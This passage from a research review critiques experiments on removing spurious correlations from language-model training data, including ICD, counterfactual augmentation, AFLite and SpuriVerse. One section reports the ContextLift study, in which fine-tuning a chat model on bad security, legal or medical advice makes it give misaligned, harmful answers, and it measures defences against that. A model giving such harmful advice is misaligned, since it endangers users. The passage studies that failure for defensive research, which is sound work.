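| PAWS | 62.2 | 61.9 | 65.3 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| **New tasks** | | | | | | |
| MMLU | 60.3 | 59.4 | 61.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| BBH | 41.5 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 44.9 | 46.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.7 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 27.3 |

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks that were hard for earlier language models. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people would answer with a familiar but false claim.

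### Which differences exceed the spread between runs

Sun and colleagues report the standard deviation of each score, which is between 0.1 and 0.6 points. For two averages of three runs with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is

√((s₁² + s₂²)/3)

For Llama on HANS, the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.4, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.26 points. The gain of 2.9 points is therefore about 11 standard errors. With so few runs, a difference needs to be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level.

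By this measure, the gains on SNLI, MRPC, HANS, PAWS and TruthfulQA are clear for both models. Gemma's gains of 0.5 points on MMLU and 1.6 on BBH also pass. Llama's gains of 0.7 and 0.8 on the same benchmarks are right at the threshold, so rounding in the published figures could determine whether they pass. Llama's gain on IMDB, about 25 more correctly classified reviews out of 25,000, is within the spread. On SQuAD 2.0, Llama's gain of 0.4 points passes, but Gemma's gain of 0.3 does not.

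The paper describes ICD as maintaining in-distribution performance, which is only roughly true. Both models lost about half a point on QQP, well outside the spread, and half a point on MNLI, just inside it. Some loss is expected if a model stops using a shortcut that works on those datasets. Wrong labels in the rewritten examples would also lower the scores.

Most of Razor's losses are less certain than the paper implies. Sun and colleagues use its lower scores on MRPC and PAWS to argue that prior knowledge about the form of a bias doesn't suit every task. But with Razor, Llama lost only 0.3 points on each, which is within the spread, and Gemma's losses of 0.9 and 0.5 are close to the threshold. Llama's 0.8-point loss with Razor on QQP is clear, but it lost almost as much with ICD.

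The spread between runs doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues don't say whether each run used a new sample of examples or a new set of rewrites. The MRPC validation set they tested on is also small, with only 408 pairs, so Llama's gain of 2.1 points is about nine pairs. Another sample of news sentences might produce a noticeably different gain, although Gemma improved by almost as much, which is reassuring.

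### What the gains on inference and paraphrase suggest

SNLI has the largest gain of any transfer test set, at 4.0 points for Llama and 2.2 for Gemma. If overlap predicted the label in SNLI as well as it does in MNLI, a model that stopped relying on it should have lost accuracy, other things being equal. The shortcut explanation therefore requires the overlap bias to be weaker or different in SNLI. Du and colleagues made the same assumption when they tested CAL, writing that two datasets may have different bias distributions. The ICD paper does not report the information gain of overlap in any of its test sets, so the assumption remains unchecked.

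The ordinary models also left a lot of room for improvement. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored 80.1% on SNLI after ordinary training on MNLI. Llama and Gemma, which are much larger and newer, scored only 71.2% and 63.6% here, probably in part because they were trained on only 10,000 MNLI examples. Gemma's score was low even on MNLI, which suggests that the training settings, the same for both models, may not have suited it. With a baseline this weak, more varied wording or more answers in the right format could raise the score without changing how the model uses overlap. The paper doesn't report how many answers were valid.

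As well as measuring accuracy on HANS, Sun and colleagues plotted the probability that each model gave to the correct answer on items where the overlap shortcut is wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models gave the correct answer a very low probability on many of these items. After ICD, they did so on fewer items.

This could happen if the models relied less on overlap, but also if they just answered "entailment" less often. Such a shift can raise overall accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95% of the entailed HANS items right and 44% of the others, for an average of 69.5%. If it then answers "entailment" less often and scores 88% and 57%, the average rises to 72.5%, which is close to Llama's actual change. Separate scores for entailed and non-entailed items would help settle the question, but the paper gives only the average.

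The paraphrase results are somewhat harder to explain this way. About two thirds of the MRPC validation pairs are paraphrases, whereas most PAWS pairs are not. A model that only answered "not a paraphrase" more often would probably do better on PAWS but might do worse on MRPC. Both models improved on both datasets, though a model that had been labelling far too many pairs as paraphrases could also do that just by using the label less often.

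The PAWS scores are still low. Sun and colleagues do not specify which part of PAWS they used, but their example, about whether Ann or Peggy loses her visitation rights, reads more like the part made from Wikipedia sentences. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 56% on that part, compared with Gemma's 60.5% after ICD. On the part made from Quora questions, it would score about 69%, more than either model achieved. ICD appears to have reduced the errors on pairs with high overlap, but not to have come close to eliminating them.

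### Sentiment and question answering

ICD had almost no effect on sentiment results, which agrees with the null result Ravuru and Srivastava obtained when they debiased BERT on IMDB patterns. The models already scored over 95% on both sentiment datasets, so few errors were left for any method to correct. Sun and colleagues do show one review that Llama got right only after ICD. It calls a film "not-so-serious" and praises an actor for "not a bad performance". The trial had no challenge set for sentiment, which might have shown a larger effect of negation.

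The paper does not say whether its SQuAD 2.0 test included unanswerable questions, which affects how to interpret the question-answering results. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0's validation set have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to say so. A model trained on the original SQuAD would probably invent answers to many of them, yet both models' SQuAD 2.0 scores are within about a point of their SQuAD scores. Sun and colleagues may have tested only the answerable questions. If so, the transfer test set came from the same questions as the in-distribution test and would not measure transfer.

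Sun and colleagues also present two questions about a passage on the Scottish Parliament. The passage explains that a member can introduce a member's bill, while an outside proposer can submit a private bill. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama answered both questions with the member. After ICD, it correctly chose the outside proposer for the question about private bills. They attribute the error to popularity bias, since a member of parliament is better known than an outside proposer. But neither phrase names a particular person, and the model could equally have picked the option that came first in the passage, or confused the two kinds of bill.

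### Why TruthfulQA needs its own explanation

Llama gained 8.1 points on TruthfulQA, twice its gain on SNLI and more than ten times its gain on MMLU. One would expect balancing overlap to help most on similar tasks, where models can use overlap as a clue, and less on dissimilar ones such as TruthfulQA, which has no premises or sentence pairs to compare. Sun and colleagues count the result as an improvement in general ability and don't explain it further.

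The question-answering data are one possible source. Training on more examples with obscure answers might make a model less likely to give the most familiar answer, which is often wrong on TruthfulQA. Razor did not alter those data and changed the TruthfulQA score by less than a point in either direction, which fits this explanation. But the link is weak, because ICD balanced how famous the people and places were, whereas TruthfulQA is mostly about how popular beliefs are.

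Negation could also affect the TruthfulQA results. Truthful answers on TruthfulQA often deny something, for instance that cracking one's knuckles has any particular effect. If ICD made negation words more common in the training data, or less associated with bad outcomes, the model might give such answers a higher probability just because they contain those words.

Llama was also fine-tuned on text it had rewritten itself. This probably changes a model less than fine-tuning on other people's writing, so Llama may have retained more of its earlier knowledge. Gemma, which was fine-tuned on Llama's text, gained only 3.2 points. This fits the explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

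The cause would be easier to identify if one copy of Llama were fine-tuned with only the question-answering data rewritten, and another with only the sentiment data rewritten. Scores from before any fine-tuning are also needed to tell whether ICD added to the models' general ability or limited the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Such damage is plausible, because Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse on unseen tasks.

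The size of the gain is also hard to judge without knowing the test format. TruthfulQA has several multiple-choice versions and a free-answer version, and the paper specifies only that the measure is accuracy. Before ICD, Gemma scored 24.1% and Llama scored 44.7%, although Gemma was 8 points better on MMLU. In the version with one true option among several false ones, random guessing would score a little over 20%. If the trial used that version, Gemma's original score was close to chance, and even its improved score would mean little.

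BBH has a milder form of the same problem. Sun and colleagues scored it by exact match, which counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Some of the gain could therefore come from better formatting, as in Kung and Peng's experiments on instruction tuning.

### Balancing or merely rewriting

ICD removes the link between a feature and the answer, but it also replaces some of the human-written text with a language model's wording. Sun and colleagues did not include a control for the second change. Such a control would have Llama rewrite the same number of examples while keeping their overlap, negation and labels as they were, so that the wording would be equally new but the original bias would remain. If a model trained on this data also improved on SNLI and HANS, balancing could not explain all of ICD's improvement.

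Razor is a partial substitute, since it also rewrites examples but does not balance a feature against the label. Its gains for Llama were 1.2 points on SNLI and 0.7 on HANS, compared with 4.0 and 2.9 for ICD, and it did not help on PAWS. This is evidence that rewriting alone does not automatically produce ICD's gains. However, the comparison is not matched, because Razor chooses examples by a different score, may rewrite a different number of them, and left the question-answering data unchanged.

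The trial also didn't test balancing without rewriting. Weighting the original examples, or dropping some of them, could remove the same correlation without the risks of machine-written text. If weighting worked as well, rewriting, the most laborious part of ICD, would be unnecessary. Rewriting may still have an advantage because it creates new examples of rare combinations, such as entailed pairs that share few words.

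The paper also doesn't report how many examples Llama rewrote, how often it failed three times, or how much information gain each feature had before and after rebalancing. ICD is designed to reduce information gain, so the before-and-after figures would show whether scores improved most on the datasets with the most gain to remove.

### Wrong labels and false facts

ICD checks that a rewritten example has the intended feature value, but not that its label is still correct. Suppose a premise describes two dogs running through a field, and the hypothesis is "Two dogs are running". To lower the overlap, Llama could write "A pair of canines is on the move", which still follows from the premise. If it wrote "Some animals are playing a game", the overlap would also fall and the pair would pass the check, but the dataset would still label it "entailment" when the correct label would now be "neutral".

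Errors of this kind are probably not rare, since even some of GPT-4o's edits to MNLI in Ravuru and Srivastava's study were borderline. Llama 3.1 8B is a smaller model, and changing overlap by a large amount is harder than removing a single word. The errors would also be one-sided. In the invented dataset of 3,000 pairs, all 200 entailed pairs that ICD rewrites end up with low overlap, so any wrong labels among them would teach the model to answer "entailment" too readily when two sentences share few words.

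A different risk in question answering is that rewriting a passage can introduce false statements about real people. Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a passage in which the writer calls Curry the greatest basketball player "rather than MORGAN Moses". The rewritten passage swaps the two names, so that the obscure player becomes the answer. This works because the passage states an opinion and contains all the information needed to answer the question. The same swap in an encyclopaedia article would make the article false.

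Training may not harm a model that reads the passage, and could even teach it to rely on the passage more than on its memory. But the TriviaQA questions in Wei and colleagues' collection come without a passage. If a question asks who painted the Mona Lisa, an obscure name is a wrong answer. To keep the example true, Llama would need to write a new question about a little-known person, and a small model's knowledge is least reliable for such people.

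The paper does not explain how ICD handled these questions. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose slightly for both models, so there is no sign of serious damage. However, a test on the original questions would not detect any false claims the models had learned about obscure people.

The fame check is also somewhat circular. ICD uses the model from the initial fine-tuning to judge whether a person or place is well known. That model is assumed to have a popularity bias, and its judgements depend on how often a name occurred in its training data. If "little-known" in practice means "unfamiliar to this model", the rebalanced data may not be balanced for a model with different training data.

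### One balanced feature among many

The trial doesn't test ICD's promised advantage over methods that need a list of known biases, because researchers already knew about all the features that ICD balanced. They had been using HANS and PAWS to test for overlap shortcuts since 2019. Someone familiar with this work could have chosen word overlap without CAL and run the rest of the procedure. CAL's ability to find the feature unaided is useful, but the benefit would show only if CAL found a feature that researchers hadn't already identified.

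The choice of challenge sets also favours ICD, because both target overlap, the feature that ICD balanced. Testing MNLI-trained models on misleading negation or sentence length would have shown whether other shortcuts became weaker, stayed the same or replaced overlap. Sun and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a few examples that the method is resilient to "different biased features".

The May 2025 version of the ICD paper was a preprint under review, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest follow-up is from the same group, *Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025). They built an inference benchmark in which every item has five biased features and used it to compare several debiasing methods, including CAL but not ICD.

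They began by checking which known biases still affected ChatGPT-4o. For sentence length, they gave it 3,000 examples with equal numbers of each label in which the hypothesis was more than five words shorter than the premise. It answered "entailment" 43.7% of the time, instead of the correct 33.3%. They then selected five features that all pushed the model towards "entailment":

- a hypothesis much shorter than the premise
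- high word overlap
- high similarity in meaning
- a speculative word such as "might"
- a man in the hypothesis and a mostly male occupation in the premise

Templates combined these features into 12,000 items with equal numbers of each label. The table shows accuracy without solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50% on HANS and 33% on the new benchmark:

| Model | HANS | Five biases | Five biases, with CAL | Five biases, with batch calibration |
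|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 83.8% | 49.1% | – | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 38.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.4% | 40.8% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.8% | 34.2% | 36.6% | 40.3% |

Batch calibration averages a model's scores for each answer over many inputs and corrects for any general preference, without looking for biased features. It did about as well as CAL on two models and better on Qwen3, which suggests that much of the problem was an overall lean towards "entailment". Because all five features point to that same answer, it is hard to tell from the benchmark whether a method removes shortcuts or merely makes the answer less common.

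Some of the answers marked as errors may be reasonable. One premise describes Morgan, a scholar who visits the park regularly, and the hypothesis begins "He might visit the park regularly". The official label is "neutral", because the premise never states that Morgan is a man. Many readers would assume that "he" refers to Morgan and answer "entailment". Sun, Kan and colleagues regard this as gender bias, but it is also how people normally interpret a pronoun. The low scores therefore probably exaggerate how badly the models cope with several biases.

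A later version of the benchmark paper added newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, and compared their answers with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning usually helped slightly. Errors remained concentrated in the neutral and contradiction items.

The same version includes a smaller experiment that is more relevant to ICD's choice to balance one feature. It tested two features of SNLI pairs that favour different labels. High similarity in meaning favours "entailment", while low word overlap favours "neutral". Gemma 3 27B scored 71.5% on pairs with only low overlap, 73.6% on pairs with only high similarity, and 74.3% on pairs with both. Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.2%, 64.9% and 65.3%, respectively. Sun, Kan and colleagues infer that opposing biases partly cancel out.

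The differences are small, and the three sets contain different sentences that may not be equally difficult. But if biases cancel out, balancing one could make a model worse on some examples. A model that no longer associated low overlap with "neutral" would have nothing to offset its tendency to associate similar meaning with entailment. Similarity in meaning was second on CAL's list for inference, and ICD did not balance it.

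## Other trials of rebalanced and counterfactual training data

Nobody seems to have repeated the ICD trial, so independent evidence on rebalancing must come from related methods. The best-studied is counterfactual augmentation, in which people edit a training example just enough to change its correct label, and a model then trains on both versions. ICD instead keeps the label and changes the biased feature. Researchers first tried counterfactual augmentation on small classifiers, where it helped with sentiment but not with natural language inference. More recent trials test it on chat models and models that answer questions about images.

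### Edits that reverse the label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired crowdworkers to revise IMDB film reviews. Workers had to reverse the sentiment of each review, from negative to positive or positive to negative, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

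These edits balance many features at once. If a worker leaves the word "horror" in a review, the word appears once with each label. The same is true of everything else the workers leave unchanged, so all these features meet ICD's condition of equal counts without anyone having to name them. Simple classifiers treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one when trained on the original reviews, but not when trained on both the original and edited versions.

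The table shows accuracy after training on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half revised. The Bi-LSTM is an older type of network without pretraining:

| Test set | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, half revised | BERT, original | BERT, half revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 80.4% | 81.5% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Revised IMDB | 59.6% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% | 82.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% |
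| Yelp reviews | 78.0% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Tweets | 55.3% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 82.9% |

The revised IMDB reviews came from the same workers as the training data, so the high scores on them are close to in-distribution results. The last three rows are better evidence because they use transfer test sets and equal amounts of training data. Across five types of model, training on the revised reviews helped in 14 of 15 such comparisons. The gains were much smaller for BERT than for the Bi-LSTM, perhaps because BERT's pretraining had already included more varied text.

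Edited text can also contain clues of its own. BERT learned to tell revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy. Being revised does not predict the label, since half of the revised reviews are positive. But if "horror" leans negative in the originals, it must lean positive in their revised versions, so a model that could tell the two apart could still use the word to predict the label, which is the exclusive-or pattern again. The gains on other datasets suggest that the models did not mainly learn this pattern.

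Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit pairs from SNLI, the photo-caption inference dataset, changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels. This produced 8,300 training pairs, including the originals. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs but 44.0% after training on the edited set, so the hypotheses alone had become less useful for predicting the label. For BERT, which was given both sentences, training on the edited set raised accuracy on pairs with edited premises from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%. The researchers did not test the inference models on another dataset.

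### The inference gains did not transfer

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on a set of 8,300 edited and original pairs, and separately on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, then tested the models on MNLI. The set with edited pairs gave no higher median accuracy than the ordinary samples. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 original pairs did improve accuracy, but adding ordinary pairs improved it as much.

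The edited data also made one shortcut worse. A challenge set for negation adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. Models trained on the edited data did worse on this set than models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, or even on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Adding "no" or "not" is an easy way to make a hypothesis false, so workers may well choose it when they want a small edit.

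Every model scored below 3% on the HANS-style examples, presumably on the ones where the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Even training on the edited data had therefore barely reduced reliance on that shortcut.

Small edits also produce repetitive text. The edited dataset contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, crowdworkers' time would be better spent on writing new examples.

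The two studies are compatible, because the successful transfer was in sentiment and the failed one in inference. One likely reason for the difference is that a film review expresses an opinion in many places, so reversing it requires changing many words, whereas a single word can reverse the label of an inference pair. The choice of test set may also matter, because the shortcut works on MNLI too, so a model gains little there by no longer using it. But the test set can't fully explain the difference, since ICD improved accuracy on SNLI after training on MNLI.

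### Edits that vary too little

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how edits can hide useful features as well as biased ones. In its example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". In the resulting pair, "two" appears once with "entailment" and once with "contradiction", so it doesn't help predict the label. But the number of children matters, since changing "two" to "three" would also make the hypothesis false. Training only on edits to verbs gives a model no evidence of this.

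Balancing the data therefore makes "two" uninformative about entailment, just as it makes "horror" uninformative about sentiment. Joshi and He prove that a simple linear model can make larger errors when trained on data that edits too few of the meaningful features than when trained on no edited data.

They tested the idea by sorting the SNLI edits into types. Each model in the table is RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 examples, which were either ordinary SNLI pairs or 700 originals with one type of edit. The columns show its accuracy on each type of edit:

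| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

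Training on edited data gave worse results than training on ordinary SNLI pairs in 11 of the 15 comparisons that tested a type of edit missing from the training data. Training on phrase replacements worked best on unseen types, probably because that category includes many kinds of change. When Joshi and He included more types of edit but kept the training set the same size, accuracy on MNLI rose.

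The results were much better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Edited data beat ordinary data in 10 of 12 comparisons on types of edit not seen in training. After training with replaced words, accuracy on replaced phrases rose from 69.0% to 80.8%. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, compared with half in the SNLI experiment, so the models could still learn from thousands of ordinary questions. This may explain the better results, although the tasks also differ and all the test questions were edits from the same project.

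Joshi and He also report that the edited SNLI data had stronger overlap and negation biases than existing inference datasets. Crowdworkers who make minimal edits can evidently fall into habits, as the writers of the original hypotheses did.

### Larger edits, new examples and filtering

If small edits are the problem, larger ones might help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write counterfactual versions of film reviews that stayed close to the originals but could change more of the wording. Training on these versions improved sentiment classification on IMDB and on other data. In some settings it worked better than training on human edits.

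Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained language models to generate new inference pairs instead of editing existing ones. They then used the z-statistic from Gardner and colleagues' audits to find and discard pairs that contributed to spurious correlations. They did this for both SNLI and MNLI, and report that models trained on the new datasets generalised better than models trained on the originals in every setting they tested.

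They also did well on "hard" examples, which a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Combining the new data with a product of experts, the training method that Ravuru and Srivastava also used, gave the best results at the time on the hard parts of SNLI and MNLI. This is evidence that rebalanced inference data can transfer when the examples are new rather than minimally edited. But new wording may account for some of the gain, as in the ICD trial.

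Another option is to delete examples without adding any. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning, introduced a filtering method called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. A language model turns each example into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For WinoGrande, this was RoBERTa, after fine-tuning on 6,000 of the 53,000 examples. The final dataset excludes those 6,000.
2. Simple linear classifiers train on random subsets of these lists and predict the labels of the remaining examples.
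3. Each example's score is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions for it.
4. AFLite deletes the examples with the highest scores, on the grounds that a simple classifier could probably solve them only by using an artefact.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models predict the order of events, used 20 rounds of training and removed examples with scores above 0.8. An example predicted correctly nine times out of ten would score 0.9 and be removed.

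According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), AFLite can remove examples with spurious patterns that nobody has identified before, whereas earlier methods for inference data targeted known ones. Its main weakness is that it assumes a simple classifier gets an example right because of a spurious pattern, when the example may just be easy. For instance, deleting a review that calls a film wonderful removes a valid example of how language expresses praise.

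Gururangan and colleagues had already warned that removing easy examples can reverse a bias instead of eliminating it. Filtering also adds no new examples of rare combinations, so if the original dataset contains very few, a model trained on the filtered version will still have few to learn from.

### Separating a topic from bad advice

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) applied counterfactual data to a chat model. Fine-tuning on bad advice in one area can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, as in the experiments with insecure code. A common defence is to mix in general requests with good answers. Mai and Kaczér found that this defence could fail when a user mentioned the area of the bad advice, even if the question was about something else. They attribute this to a spurious correlation in the training data. Medical topics, for example, appear there only with bad answers,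 so the model can learn to give bad answers whenever the topic is medical.

ContextLift adds examples that break the link. A program searches each fine-tuning prompt for opening sentences that describe the user's situation, stopping at the first request. It then attaches these sentences to copies of the general requests and leaves the good answers unchanged. No language model writes anything, and nobody has to label the data or name the topic.

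Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice. They added 1,080 general examples, or 540 general examples and 540 copies of them. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to broad questions that followed a sentence about the relevant area:

| Training data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
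| General examples | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them, each included twice | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with an everyday situation | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| ContextLift | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Unlike the ICD trial, this one has controls that show which change mattered. Every defence used the same amount of training, and repeating the general examples did not help, so the improvement came from the added sentences. Without the cue sentence, ordinary safety data and ContextLift both left between 1% and 6% of answers misaligned, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem.

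Sentences from everyday chats, unrelated to the bad advice, produced about three quarters of the improvement over simple repetition. The model may therefore have learned something fairly general, such as responding to the request rather than the situation the user describes. This is some evidence of transfer to an unseen shortcut, since these copies did not break the link between the legal or medical topic and bad answers.

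Here, a modest number of clear exceptions was enough, even though the data were still not balanced. If every prompt in the bad-advice data counts as having the topic, then with ordinary safety data the topic fully determines whether the answer is good or bad, and its information gain is 0.65 bits. ContextLift reduces the gain only to about 0.25 bits, and 91% of the examples with the topic still have bad answers. But the request itself still distinguishes the examples with good answers from those with bad ones, so the model has another rule that fits all the examples.

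ContextLift limits where a harmful model does harm, but it does not correct the bad advice. When users directly asked for advice in the relevant area, 93% to 99% of the answers were still misaligned. Mai and Kaczér count this as a success because a defence should leave the fine-tuned task unchanged.

In a further test on four harmless tasks, including algebra with altered rules and questions in Faroese, the method's accuracy stayed within 1.3 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuning. The main trial used a single model, and one language model judged the answers. The test sentences and the copied sentences came from the same areas, so the method may work less well against cues that the fine-tuning prompts do not contain.

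### Training on many shortcuts at once

Most trials balance a feature and then test the same one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, asked whether training against some shortcuts helps models avoid others. Their models answer multiple-choice questions about images, so the results may not carry over to text, but few other trials test this as directly.

The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o and human reviewers looked for errors that a misleading feature might explain, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene seem rainy. For each candidate, an image generator produced ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with the feature. This left 124 questions, each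 with a different misleading feature.

They then fine-tuned two models on some of the features and tested them on others. "Unseen" in the table means original questions with features that were not in the training data, while "ordinary" means questions without a known misleading feature:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen | Llama, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
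| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading questions | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic and ordinary | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the synthetic pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen features. Training on ordinary questions had little or no such effect, so familiarity with the format can't explain the gain. Each test had only about 25 original questions, but the models also improved by more than 30 points on the larger set of synthetic pictures with unseen features.

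Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene instead of its most striking feature. But Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points, which may mean that it learned to avoid the most obvious answer. In the synthetic training pictures, the answer that the misleading feature suggests is always wrong. For example, umbrellas appear with sunshine but never with rain. Avoiding the obvious answer would therefore work in training, but it would be a new shortcut and would cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

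Pictures of umbrellas in the rain would help distinguish the two explanations. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy but reduced the gain on unseen features, as one would expect if the models had learned to avoid obvious answers.

Prompting the models to look for misleading features helped less but also did less harm. Qwen's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 51.6% on the full set of 124 questions, and from 70.2% to 72.2% on ordinary questions.

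### Replacing biased answers

When the correct rule is known exactly, researchers can train on the answers it gives. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, did this for a forecasting bias, the tendency to expect recent trends to continue. Their first test used artificial number series in which

x_t = ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

Here x_t is the value at time t, ε_t is random noise, and ρ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. The best forecast of the next value is ρx_t. If the last value was 30, the best forecast is 6 when ρ is 0.2 and 0 when ρ is 0. A forecaster who overreacts would give a number closer to 30.

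They measured overreaction with a coefficient that compares changes in a forecast with its later errors. A rational forecaster would have a coefficient of zero, and a negative coefficient means overreaction. For series with ρ = 0, Qwen3-32B had a coefficient of −0.46. Adding a warning about the bias to the prompt changed the coefficient only to −0.44. After fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples with the best forecast as the answer, the coefficient was −0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. The other five values of ρ followed the same pattern, although the warning helped more when ρ was high.

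Forecasts can be poor even when the coefficient is near zero. The model also had to forecast the value two steps ahead, for which the best forecast is again 0 when ρ = 0. After fine-tuning, these forecasts varied less, but their average rose from 3.0 to 6.0, further from the best forecast.

The second test used monthly returns of large US companies. The model trained on data from 2001 to 2011 and forecast returns from 2016 to 2024. An extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised its forecast by 0.39 points before fine-tuning and lowered it by 0.12 points after fine-tuning. The actual returns were only 0.05 points lower, so the fine-tuned model seems to have overcorrected.

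This trial is good evidence that fine-tuning can change a bias that prompts barely affect. But it tested only new data for the same forecasting tasks. The method also differs from rebalancing, because it supplies better answers instead of breaking a correlation between a feature and the answer.

### Balancing skills instead of features

Some research on instruction tuning uses "balance" to mean that training data should support many skills, such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. This aim differs from removing biased features, and success at one is only weak evidence of success at the other.

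Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, proposed a method called BIDS. It starts with estimates of how much each training example i would help on each sample question j. Some tasks have larger estimates than others for reasons unrelated to how much a model could improve on them, so BIDS puts them on a common scale:

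A′_ij = (A_ij − μ_j)/σ_j

Here A_ij is the original estimate, and μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of all the estimates for question j. BIDS builds the dataset one example at a time, each time adding the example whose normalised estimate on any one question is furthest above the average for the examples already chosen. This favours examples that help where the current selection is weak.

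Llama 3 8B averaged 47.1 on seven benchmarks after four passes through the 15% of examples that BIDS selected, compared with 46.9 after one pass through the full dataset and 46.7 after four. The small advantage came mainly from a test of following precise instructions, on which BIDS scored 23.4, compared with 17.5 for one pass through the full dataset. On the other six benchmarks, the full dataset did slightly better on average, at 51.8 against 51.0. The sample questions BIDS used came from the same seven benchmarks, so these results do not show transfer to unseen tasks.

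Zhao, Du and colleagues, in *Beyond IID*, instead measured how 29 categories of instruction affect one another. They added 2,000 examples of one category to a balanced dataset, fine-tuned a model, and checked how its performance on every other category changed. Programming examples helped with mathematics, for instance, but hurt on open-domain questions. They turned the results into a number γ_ji, which estimates how many examples of category i one example of category j is worth, and used it to choose the share w_j of each category:

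maximise Σ_i Σ_j α_j γ_ji w_j, where the shares w_j add up to 1

The weight α_j represents the importance of category j. As written, the formula would put nearly all the data into the category with the highest total, so the procedure presumably had further limits. Llama 3 8B trained on 50,000 examples selected this way scored 7.51 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.13 when the examples were chosen by quality alone.

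Zhao and colleagues found that training on one category can make a model worse at another, which is a reason to test for side effects after rebalancing inference or paraphrase data. But neither method measures whether a feature within a category predicts the answer, so a dataset with an ideal share of inference examples could still have "not" in most of its contradictions.

### How far the gains carried

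The table sorts the trials that targeted a bias by how far the test was from the training data:

| Type of test | Better results | No gain, or worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, other data | Sentiment, in Kaushik and colleagues' trial; generated inference data; forecasts | MNLI, after training on edited SNLI pairs |
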